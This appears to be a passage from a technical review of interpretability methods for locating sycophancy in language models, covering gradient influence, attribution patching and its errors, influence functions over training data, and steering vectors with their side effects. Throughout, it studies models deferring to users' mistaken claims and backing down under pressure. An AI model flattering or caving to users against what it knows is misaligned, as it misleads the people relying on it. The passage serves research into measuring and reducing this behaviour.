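None of the versions produced a false alarm. The best influence-based experts used less than a quarter of the layer's 4,096 units, and as few as 1% were enough to match the full network. Activation-based experts needed at least half the units to match it, and those with close to 1% recognised nothing. A unit can be very active on pictures of pelicans without affecting the classification. Leino and colleagues chose the expert sizes that gave the best results, so the gains over the full network are probably somewhat overstated, but both kinds of expert had that advantage. Research on traits could make a similar mistake by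 selecting the units that are most active during sycophantic replies.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, applied the method to BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. In one task, BERT had to choose between "is" and "are". Their quantity of interest was the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one, where a logit is a word's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. They measured influence along whole paths through the network, which by the chain rule is the product of the derivatives from each step to the next. There were too many paths to check, so they built each one greedily, adding the position with the most influence at every layer. On sentences such as "the farmer that the lawyers love is/are…", BERT was right 96% of the time, the same as the full model, when they kept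 only the positions on paths with positive influence and zeroed the rest. Keeping random paths instead gave 55% accuracy.

Lu and colleagues averaged only over points between a sentence and a blank input, so each path explained one sentence. To describe a tendency across sentences, they measured how consistent the paths were. If $p_n$ is the share of sentences whose path includes node *n*, their score is the average over nodes of the entropy of $p_n$, which is zero when every sentence uses the same nodes. Across six grammatical tasks, BERT performed better where its paths were more consistent. Six tasks are few, but the individual paths suggest a reason. When the subject was singular, influence from the word "that" followed the same route as influence from the subject, as if "that" were a singular pronoun. When the subject was plural, influence from "that" took another route. BERT was therefore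 often right in the singular case partly for a bad reason, which an average over all the sentences would have obscured.

### The quantity of interest for sycophancy

For multiple-choice questions, the natural quantity is comparative:

$$q(x) = \text{logit}(\text{user's answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{correct answer})$$

Units that only help the model process the question or the format tend to raise both logits, so subtracting one logit from the other removes most of their effect. *D* would contain questions that the model answers correctly on its own, each with a user's mistaken claim added.

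A unit may favour the wrong answer whether or not the user mentions it, so the researcher subtracts the same quantity measured on a neutral version of the prompt, as in the paired tests of behaviour. Another problem is that *q* measures a margin, whereas a caving rate counts changed answers. If *q* is −8 on a prompt, a unit that adds 4 has a large effect on *q*, but the model still prefers the right answer. A unit's mean influence on *q* can therefore come mostly from prompts on which the model never caves.

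Free text has no pair of logits to subtract. There the quantity is the trait score itself, the expected score from the judge *J*. One can't differentiate a human judge, and a sampled reply jumps from one wording to another, but neither fact prevents the calculation. Let ε be a small amount that the researcher adds to unit *j* at every token, and let $p_\varepsilon(y \mid x)$ be the resulting probability of reply *y*. For one prompt, the expected score is the sum over all possible replies of $p_\varepsilon(y \mid x)\,J(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on ε, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Therefore

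$$\frac{dT}{d\varepsilon} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\varepsilon(\cdot \mid x)}\left[J(x,y)\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log p_\varepsilon(y \mid x)\right]$$

To estimate this, the researcher samples replies, has the judge score them, and averages the derivatives of the replies' log-probabilities, weighting each by its reply's score. Reinforcement learning uses the same formula, called REINFORCE or policy gradient, to train models on rewards. *Learning to Present*, a 2026 paper on training models to make slides, notes that the judge's score is only a weight, "never differentiated through".

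Other researchers have applied the formula inside models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes training steering vectors with it while the rest of the model stays fixed. Since those vectors start at zero, the gradient at the first step is exactly the influence of adding a small vector at that layer. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) uses a version of the formula to score internal components on each sample, then pools the scores over a dataset. Both papers deal with reasoning, where the reward can be a correct answer, but a sycophancy judge could supply the reward instead.

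The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average but noisy, so any one batch of samples can be off. Suppose a model caves 30% of the time and a unit raises the log-odds of caving by exactly its activation. The true derivative is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The log-probability derivative is 0.7 for a reply that caves and −0.3 for one that doesn't. Each sample is this derivative times *J*, which is 1 if the reply caves and 0 if it doesn't, so the samples are 0.7 or 0. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 233 replies.

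Subtracting a baseline from the score reduces the number of replies needed. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, shows that the estimate stays unbiased as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the reply. With the average score of 0.3 as the baseline, 76 replies are enough in this example. But real replies are longer, and the unit will also affect words unrelated to caving. If there are 200 such words, each adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the number of replies needed rises to nearly 3,900. An inconsistent judge adds more noise. *Learning to Present* puts the noise of its model-based scores at about 0.10 and stores each score for reuse, which makes results repeatable but also preserves any mistakes.

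Each sample requires a full reply, a judgement and a backward pass, which computes the gradients for every unit at once. Testing units by ablation would instead require new replies and judgements for each one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) avoids the judge by taking one reply sampled from the model and finding the components needed to reproduce it. This takes much less computation, but it explains the whole wording of one reply, and the flattery may be a small part of that.

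### Gradients and averaged causal effects

Influence measures sensitivity to a small nudge. Ablation and patching make a full replacement and measure what happens. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the average version for patching. Take pairs of prompts, *x* with the behaviour and *x′* without it, replace unit *j*'s activation on *x* with its activation on *x′*, and average the change in the quantity:

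$$I_j = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim D}\left[q\big(x \mid z_j \leftarrow z_j(x')\big) - q(x)\right]$$

For sycophancy, *x* could contain the user's mistaken claim and *x′* a neutral version of the question. Recent studies of sycophantic agreement patch attention heads in roughly this way. The drawback is the amount of computation required, because every unit needs its own run on every pair. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

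The usual shortcut, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, $z_j(x') - z_j(x)$, to estimate the effect of patching each unit. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all units. A unit with a derivative of 5 whose activation is the same on both prompts has a patching effect of zero, while one with a derivative of 0.5 whose activation changes by 10 may have an effect of about 5. Leino and colleagues' influence would rank the first unit far above the second. That ranking could be the useful one for a researcher planning to steer the model, but it doesn't show what produced the sycophancy.

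The shortcut also makes errors. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the shortcut's estimates with exact patching and found only a weak correlation, with an R² of 0.27. One cause is saturation. Suppose an attention head gives 99.75% of its attention to the user's stated answer. The curve that turns attention scores into weights is almost flat there, so for a patch that lowers the score by 6, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by about 0.015. It actually falls by about 0.5, more than 30 times as much. The error is worst on the prompts where the head gives the most attention to the user's answer. Kramár and colleagues fix this case by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. They also describe a second kind of error, in which a unit's direct effect and its effect through later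 layers nearly cancel, so a small error in either is large relative to the total.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to the layers after the patched unit. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the unit's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Their alternative adds the next term of the Taylor series for the whole network, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. The size of that term relative to the original estimate also indicates which estimates to distrust.

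Exact patching of one unit at a time also gives misleading results when units interact. Suppose two heads both copy the user's answer and either is enough to make the model cave. Removing one head changes nothing, so each has an average effect of zero, even though removing both stops the caving. If caving instead needs both heads, removing either one stops it entirely, and the two effects add up to 200% of the behaviour. Zhang and Wang note that the number of computations their method would need to measure all such pairs grows with the square of the number of units.

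Averaging over many prompts removes only the part of the gradient's error that varies at random. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur with the same sign across prompts of one task. They measured exact effects on some calibration prompts, took each component's mean error, and added it to the component's average estimate on new prompts. On a task of completing facts, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models. On a task of working out which person in a sentence receives something, it raised the error by 52% in one of them, probably because the calibration had favoured prompts on which a component looked important. They project that the correction saves more computation than it uses only after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

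Researchers often rank all units by gradient and patch only the top ones. This removes false positives, but a saturated head that ranks too low is never tested exactly. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining units to limit how large an effect the ranking could have missed.

### Three units and four prompts

Even with exact measurements, a mean can hide very different patterns. Suppose a researcher measures the influence of three units on *q* for four prompts.

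| Unit | Influence on each prompt | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| C | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A is consistent and B is erratic, like the two features compared earlier, but their means are equal. C affects every prompt twice as strongly as A does, yet its mean is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel. Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of cancellation was frequent in real models, so they average absolute values. They also define a cancellation ratio, which is 1 minus the ratio of the absolute value of the summed effects to the sum of their absolute values. It is 0 for A and B and 1 for C. Neither the average absolute value nor the cancellation ratio distinguishes A from B, so that comparison requires the standard deviation or, better, the individual values.

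Whether the mean misrepresents C depends on what C does. Suppose the user's wrong answer is option (a) on the first and third prompts and option (b) on the others, and C always pushes towards (a). Then C has nothing to do with the user, and a balanced set of prompts rightly cancels it out. Suppose instead that the first and third prompts are about health and the others about history. Then C increases deference on health and reduces it on history, and any account of the model's pattern of sycophancy must include it. If health questions became three-quarters of the set, C's mean would be 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, the same as A's. Reporting the mean for each kind of question would distinguish the two cases.

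Averaging absolute values also has a weakness, because noise doesn't cancel. A unit with no effect, measured with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, has an expected absolute value of about 0.8. Gradients from a judge's scores are so noisy that nearly every unit would seem to matter. A researcher would need several estimates per prompt to tell a unit like C from one with no effect.

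B's mean comes entirely from one prompt, which might be a fluke or the only example of an important kind. A bootstrap shows how fragile the result is. The researcher draws four prompts at random from the four, allowing repeats, calculates the mean, and repeats this many times. A's mean is 1 every time, but B's is 0 whenever the first prompt isn't drawn, which happens in (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, of samples.

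In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) recommend this procedure for circuits in general, with at least 100 resamples. They treat a component's average causal effect as an estimate of a population mean, like the average height in a survey. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the exact effect of a connection had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean, while gradient estimates often had a standard deviation larger than the mean. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean would therefore take about 25 prompts for the exact effect and often over 100 for gradient estimates. When they resampled the data and reran the circuit search, two circuits shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They tentatively suggest requiring at least 80% before calling a circuit stable.

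Besides the overall mean, a report on a trait should give the mean for each kind of prompt, the spread between prompts, some measure of cancellation and a bootstrap interval. It should also give the effect of removing the leading units together, since figures for single units don't show how the units interact.

Different kinds of prompt may also involve different mechanisms. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences testing whether GPT-2 small could match a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Averaging over all the templates would merge them into one circuit that the model perhaps uses for no sentence. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the same task can be worded in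 countless ways.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason for caution about that conclusion. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five small models, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits had different connections but worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of token also gave different circuits. Both this result and that of Wu and colleagues may hold, since Wu and colleagues varied the sentence structure rather than the words. Counting shared connections can't show whether a circuit is specific to its inputs, so a circuit found on health questions needs to be tested on history questions before anyone calls it specific to health.

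### From units to training examples

A researcher can differentiate the same average with respect to the weight of a training example, to find out where a trait came from. The tool is the influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, state it for any behaviour that is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, θ. With the trait score as that behaviour, the influence of training example *s* is

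$$\mathcal{I}(s) = -\,\nabla_\theta T^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(s)$$

*L*(*s*) is the training loss on the example, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over all the training data. If *s* had slightly more weight, the parameters would move in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(s)$. Multiplying this by the gradient of *T* gives the effect of that movement on the trait score. A positive result means the example promotes the trait. The formula is only approximate for a large neural network. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses it to study grammar and interprets the result as the trained model's response to giving the example more weight, not as a prediction of what retraining without the example would produce.

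Most work that traces a behavior to training examples starts from a single output. Kowal and colleagues object that the search then tends to return examples that share the output's words. For instance, a sycophantic reply about a poem may lead to other texts about poems. Averaging over many prompts should reduce this problem. Kowal and colleagues instead replace the output with the model's activation along a direction that represents the trait. This avoids the noise of sampled replies and judges, but the result depends on how well the direction represents the trait.

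They tested the method by fine-tuning two small models on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. They then removed the examples that the method ranked highest, retrained the models, and had a judge score them for traits they call "evil" and sycophancy. This substantially reduced both traits. For "evil" in one of the models, the method worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, and they report largely consistent results for sycophancy. The method took 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, about the same as ordinary influence functions. Measuring how far each example's activation lay along the direction took 57 seconds and often worked about as well. However, half of each dataset was deliberately harmful, which makes the source of a trait easier to find than when nobody planted it.

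The search also has to cover the right stage of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 open checkpoints from five model families. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, before any training on people's preferences. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every later checkpoint. A researcher who computed influence only over post-training data might find the examples that led a model to back down, but would miss where its deference to claims in the prompt came from.

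## How are steering vectors for a trait found, and what do they show?

Scoring a model's units one at a time is slow, and a trait may depend on thousands of them together. Representation engineering starts from the trait and looks for a direction in activation space that goes with it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the approach in *Representation Engineering*, where they study patterns of activation and leave aside which neurons or circuits produce them. The contrast comes from neuroscience, where one school explains thought by the connections between cells and another by activity across large populations of them. Zou and colleagues doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, partly because some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers. This is a weak argument against circuits, since a circuit can have backups, but it is a fair reason to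 study activations across many units together.

"Representation Engineering" covers both reading and control. Reading means finding a direction that tracks a property. The researchers show the model a set of texts, ask it to consider how much of the property each one has, and record the activation at the last token. They then subtract the activations in pairs and take the direction along which the differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough. They used a truthfulness direction found this way to pick answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, the picks were right 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the answers the models rated most likely. The models therefore carried information about the truth that their answers didn't reflect, as one would expect of a model that defers to users against its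 own knowledge.

Control means changing the activations along a direction to see whether the behaviour changes. Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that works for reading may not work for control.

### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later studies build on. For sycophancy, it works as follows.

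1. Take a multiple-choice question in which the user has revealed a view. Make two copies, one ending with the letter of the answer that matches the view and the other ending with the other letter.
2. Run the model on both copies and record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the result over all the pairs.
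4. While the model answers a new question, add a multiple of this average at the same layer, at every token after the user's prompt.
5. Score the answers to held-out questions with the vector added, subtracted and left out.

If $a(x_i, s_i)$ is the activation on question $x_i$ with the sycophantic letter and $a(x_i, n_i)$ the activation with the other letter, the steering vector is the difference in means over *N* pairs:

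$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, s_i) - a(x_i, n_i)\right]$$

Steering replaces each activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where the multiplier α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from the trait. The calculation needs no training and took under five minutes on a single graphics processor. (The related procedure for persona vectors starts from a written description of a trait instead of ready-made pairs.)

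Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Sycophantic examples average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 1), so the difference, *v*, is (2, 0). Adding *v* to an activation of (1, 1) gives (3, 1), the sycophantic average. The second number doesn't change because both groups have the same average for it.

Suppose the second number tracks response length, and the sycophantic examples are also longer, so they average (3, 4). The vector becomes (2, 3), and length is its larger component. Its cosine similarity with the pure trait direction is 2/√13, or about 0.55, on a scale where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Steering with this vector makes replies longer as well as more sycophantic. If the judge also tends to score long, effusive replies as more sycophantic, steering will appear to increase sycophancy more than it does. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because averaging removes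 only differences that vary randomly between pairs, and the length difference is present in every pair.

Panickssery and colleagues avoid the length problem by making the two copies differ in a single letter, but the letter can then be a confound. If the second number is 1 after "A" and −1 after "B", and the sycophantic answer is "A" in 60% of pairs, the letter alone adds 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 to the vector's second number. Making "A" the sycophantic answer in exactly half the pairs reduces this to zero.

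### The first results for sycophancy

Panickssery and colleagues built their sycophancy vector from 1,000 pairs, drawn from the questions on politics and language processing in Perez and colleagues' test. They tested it on 50 held-out questions of the same kind and on open-ended questions they wrote, with GPT-4 scoring the open-ended answers from 0 to 10. The other figures below are the average probabilities the model gave to the sycophantic answer or, on the two knowledge tests, to the correct one. For comparison, the last row shows results for the vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to be corrected or changed.

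| Test | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, multiple choice, 7B model | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy, multiple choice, 13B model | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy, open-ended, 7B model (0–10) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| TruthfulQA, 13B model | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), 13B model | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Corrigibility, multiple choice, 7B model | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

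Adding the corrigibility vector increased corrigibility and subtracting it reduced it, but both adding and subtracting the sycophancy vector made multiple-choice answers less sycophantic, though adding it had a smaller effect. Sycophancy rose and fell as intended only on the open-ended questions, and even there the steered average was low. An average of 1.26 over 50 replies could mean a slight shift in all of them, or seven replies that scored 9 and 43 that scored 0. Panickssery and colleagues chose the steering layer (layer 13 in the smaller model) by its effect on held-out test questions, which probably inflates the multiple-choice results a little.

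If a model repeats misconceptions because it expects the user to hold them, removing sycophancy should improve its score on TruthfulQA. Subtracting the sycophancy vector did raise that score by 0.02, but it lowered the general knowledge score by 0.05. Panickssery and colleagues regard the effects on general knowledge as insignificant, but the loss was larger than the gain, which matters if the goal is a more truthful model.

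They also compared steering with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,000 questions. Fine-tuning the model to give sycophantic answers brought its open-ended sycophancy score to 0.00, which they describe as a failure to generalise from multiple choice to free text. But the fine-tuned model gave the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions, while the equivalent figure for the other six behaviours was at least 84%. The training seems not to have taught sycophancy, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method generalises better.

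### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

Those results are averages, which can hide opposite effects on different prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each prompt separately. They built vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about personality and opinions, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each prompt, they raised the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the trait's answer minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of this difference against the multiplier is the prompt's steerability. Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the prompts had a negative slope, meaning that raising the multiplier moved the model away from the trait's answer.

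Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the pairs so that "A" and "B", and "Yes" and "No", each stood for the trait equally often. The vectors still worked better when one particular letter or word stood for the trait, and that letter or word differed between datasets. Balancing keeps the letter out of the vector, at least on average, but it can't ensure that the rest of the network responds equally to the vector whichever letter stands for the trait.

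They also tested whether vectors taken from plain questions still worked after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that steered well in one setting tended to steer well in the other, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average, and for some traits the vectors transferred badly. Transfer was somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved alike. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show. This pattern is also a reason to doubt that a vector from short opinion questions will control sycophancy in long conversations or with a memory profile, where models can behave very differently.

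The two models differ in size and training, yet mostly the same datasets were easy or hard to steer in both. Later work has therefore looked for the cause in the contrast pairs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of prompts the wrong way overall, and between 3% and 50% on individual datasets. It worked better on datasets whose pairs differed in similar directions. In the two-number example, suppose every pair in one dataset differs by (2, 0), while in another half the pairs differ by (2, 3) and half by (2, −3). Both datasets give the vector (2, 0), but no pair in the second points in that direction, and each has a cosine of only 0.55 with the average. A researcher can measure how closely the pairs align before steering the model.

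Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor compares the length of the steering vector with the spread of activations inside each group:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The denominator adds up the variances of all the activation's numbers, both within the examples that show the trait and within those that don't. Across models, this signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations with a known trait direction mixed into many others. The higher the ratio in these simulations, the more closely the difference in means tended to match the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91).

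The simulation's other directions vary at random, so it leaves out the confound described above. A consistent confound makes the pairs look better because it raises the ratio. If each number has a variance of 0.5 within each group, the ratio is 4/2 = 2 for the clean vector (2, 0) and 13/2 = 6.5 for the vector contaminated by length, (2, 3). Bhattarai and Alhanai note that factors that occur together with the trait can contaminate the vector, and that the correlations they report don't show whether a model uses the measured separation.

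A steering vector can be stable across samples and still depend on the prompt format. With 200 or more examples, Braun and colleagues got almost the same vector from each new sample. But when they changed how they obtained the activations, for instance by putting instructions or worked examples before the question, the vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors from all seven formats steered about equally well on average. A researcher who only resampled the examples could therefore be very confident in a direction that a different prompt format wouldn't reproduce.

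Papers give different explanations for why steering fails on particular prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, argues that a single straight direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts by their geometry. In the largest group, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the family of concepts, the activation pointed against the steering direction before steering. The paper takes this to mean that the model did not encode the concept for that prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) attributes failures to adding the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. For example, a vector that moves (1, 1) to (3, 1) also moves (3, 1) to (5, 1), which may be further than the model ever goes without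 steering. All three problems could occur in one dataset.

### Simple vectors and sparse autoencoders

Difference in means requires someone to choose the trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few of many thousands of features, and researchers hope some of these features will match the concepts they care about. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts in the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It measured how well each method detects a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and how well it steers the model to include the concept in its replies. For steering, a judge gave each reply 0 to 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of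 them gave zero overall.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The simple method beat the sparse autoencoders on both tests, and prompting the model steered it better than any vector did. The table also shows that a method can detect well but steer poorly. Probes were nearly the best at detection but the worst at steering of the methods listed, and choosing an autoencoder feature that detected better did not improve steering.

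For example, a concept might add *c* to the first number of a two-number activation, while an unrelated quantity *n* adds the same amount to both, giving (*c* + *n*, *n*). The best probe recovers *c* exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first number, so it moves activations along (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction would also lower the second number. The difference in means gives the direction (1, 0) as long as *n* has the same average in both groups.

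Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*, blaming the autoencoders' poor results largely on bad labels. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to users' topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. For several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Features chosen only by when they were active, without checking their effect, did almost as well. However, the 50 best matches are a favourable selection, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from a general list.

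Neither study is direct evidence about dispositions. Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards topics such as baseball, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is skewed towards concepts tied to particular words. Prompting's lead also matters less here than it would to a developer, because finding a prompt that changes behaviour doesn't identify anything inside the model.

### What else a sycophancy vector changes

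A sycophancy vector could lower a model's sycophancy score by making it disagree with everyone. Most evaluations wouldn't detect this because they count only agreement with false claims or with one side of an opinion. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* put both sides of 25 topics to Llama 3 8B Instruct, as described earlier, and then repeated the test with steering. The vector was the average layer 8 activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. The study computed the vector on some topics and tested it on others.

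Steering reduced sycophantic agreement far more than factual agreement. On topics where the unsteered model had agreed with both sides, such as cats and dogs, steering cut agreement by 89%. It cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real, by 14% to 20%, depending on which statements the calculation includes. Both groups started from agreement rates of around 95%, so different starting rates don't explain the difference. A random direction, tried on a subset of the items, separated the two groups by 7 percentage points, compared with 75 for the real vector, which suggests that the difference doesn't come from simply disturbing the activations.

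Steering reduced agreement more on topics where the unsteered model more readily agreed with both sides, so its effect on a topic can be predicted. The correlation was 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because the model has less agreement to lose on a topic where it already rejects one side.

The activations before sycophantic and factual agreement varied in largely different directions, so in principle the model's internal state distinguishes the two. The steering vector nevertheless overlapped with both about equally. Pooling the two kinds of agreement can produce this result. For example, disagreement might average (1, 1), sycophantic agreement (3, 1) and factual agreement (1, 3). If the two kinds of agreement are equally common, their pooled average is (2, 2). Subtracting disagreement gives (1, 1), which overlaps equally with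 both kinds. A vector from sycophantic examples alone would have been (2, 0) and would not have affected factual agreement. The study's vector came from pooled agreement, so its lack of specificity may be due as much to the choice of pairs as to steering itself. The equal overlap also doesn't explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much further than factual agreement. The paper suggests that the difference arises later, as the model writes its reply, or in individual attention heads whose signals mix in the residual stream.

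The side effect also depends on how the prompt is worded. All these figures come from prompts that asked the model to talk like a friend having a casual conversation. With neutral wording, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5% before any steering. At half strength, the vector still lowered agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70% on neutral prompts, but by only 3% on casual ones. A developer who tuned the vector on casual prompts and applied it everywhere would lose correct answers on neutral prompts, where there was almost no sycophancy to remove.

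The paper contrasts sycophancy with refusal, citing Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction mediates refusal and appears specific to it across 13 models. It does not apply the two-sided test to refusal. If the contrast holds, steering vectors for different traits are not equally trustworthy, and success with refusal is a poor guide to success with sycophancy. Steering for the two traits may also interfere, since a general push towards disagreement could overlap with the refusal direction. It is also unclear how far the sycophancy result extends to other models, because in Mistral 7B Instruct the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

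### Moving a trait and explaining it

When steering succeeds and the controls hold up, it shows that the direction can causally change the trait. This is a stronger result than a probe's correlation, but it doesn't show that the unsteered model uses the direction. Panickssery and colleagues also told the 13B model that it was an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good, which raised its multiple-choice sycophancy from 0.63 to 0.67. That increase doesn't show that the model's ordinary sycophancy comes from a hidden instruction of that kind. Adding a vector is a similar intervention from outside, but it changes the model's activations instead of its prompt.

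If each unit of movement along a direction raises the log-odds of caving by β, and a user's stated opinion shifts the activation by δ along it, then the direction accounts for roughly βδ of the opinion's effect on the log-odds. In a steering experiment, the researcher chooses how far to move the activation, so the experiment measures β but not δ. With β = 2, the direction contributes 2 to the log-odds if δ is 1 and nothing if δ is 0, even if steering along it changes the replies dramatically.

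Steering also doesn't rule out other mechanisms for the trait. A vector may act through one pathway while much of the model's ordinary behaviour depends on another. Researchers have steered agreement and praise separately, so a vector for one of them can't account for all of sycophancy.

Defenders of steering vectors can reply that experiments on natural inputs supply the missing evidence. In the first such experiment, projection, the researcher runs the model without steering, with and without the user's opinion, and measures how far each activation lies along the vector. This gives δ and shows whether the value is higher on prompts where the model then gives in to the user. Panickssery and colleagues did something close to this when they coloured the words of unsteered replies by how similar their activations were to a vector. Phrases such as "I cannot help" had activations similar to the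 refusal vector. This result is encouraging, but it covers a few chosen replies, and the published examples concern refusal and short-term reward, not sycophancy.

The second is ablation, which removes the component of each activation *h* that lies along *v*:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

If doing this makes the model cave less on ordinary prompts, the model was relying on something along that direction. Zou and colleagues recommend four kinds of evidence, including this test, which checks whether the activity is necessary for the trait. To test whether it is sufficient, they recommend removing the trait completely, then restoring only the component in question and checking whether the trait returns. Most of their own experiments measured correlations or stimulated and suppressed a direction, and they used these two stricter tests less often.

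Ablation can remove too much. With *v* = (2, 0), it turns the sycophantic average (3, 1) into (0, 1), but non-sycophantic examples average 1 on the first number, so setting that number to 1 is a fairer way to neutralise it. Ablation also removes any confound in the vector. Removing the direction (2, 3) from (3, 4) leaves roughly (0.2, −0.2), which erases the information about length as well as sycophancy, and losing either could lower the sycophancy score. The researcher therefore needs to ablate random directions for comparison and check that the model still agrees with true claims.

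If adding the vector increases caving but removing it changes nothing, the model may not use that direction, or it may have another mechanism that produces caving without it. Removing vectors can help researchers choose among the many that steer about equally well, because a direction is more likely to be part of the mechanism if removing it reduces caving in the unsteered model. More than one vector may pass this test, in which case the data do not identify a unique explanation.

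## What do persona features explain?

A steering vector for sycophancy can explain only sycophancy at best, so some researchers look for a cause that several dispositions share. To continue a conversation convincingly, a model has to predict what each speaker would say, which depends on what sort of person the speaker is. A character who flatters people probably also avoids giving bad news and backs down under pressure. If the model represents its own role in the same way, a single internal variable for the character it is playing could explain its behaviour on inputs that have little else in common.

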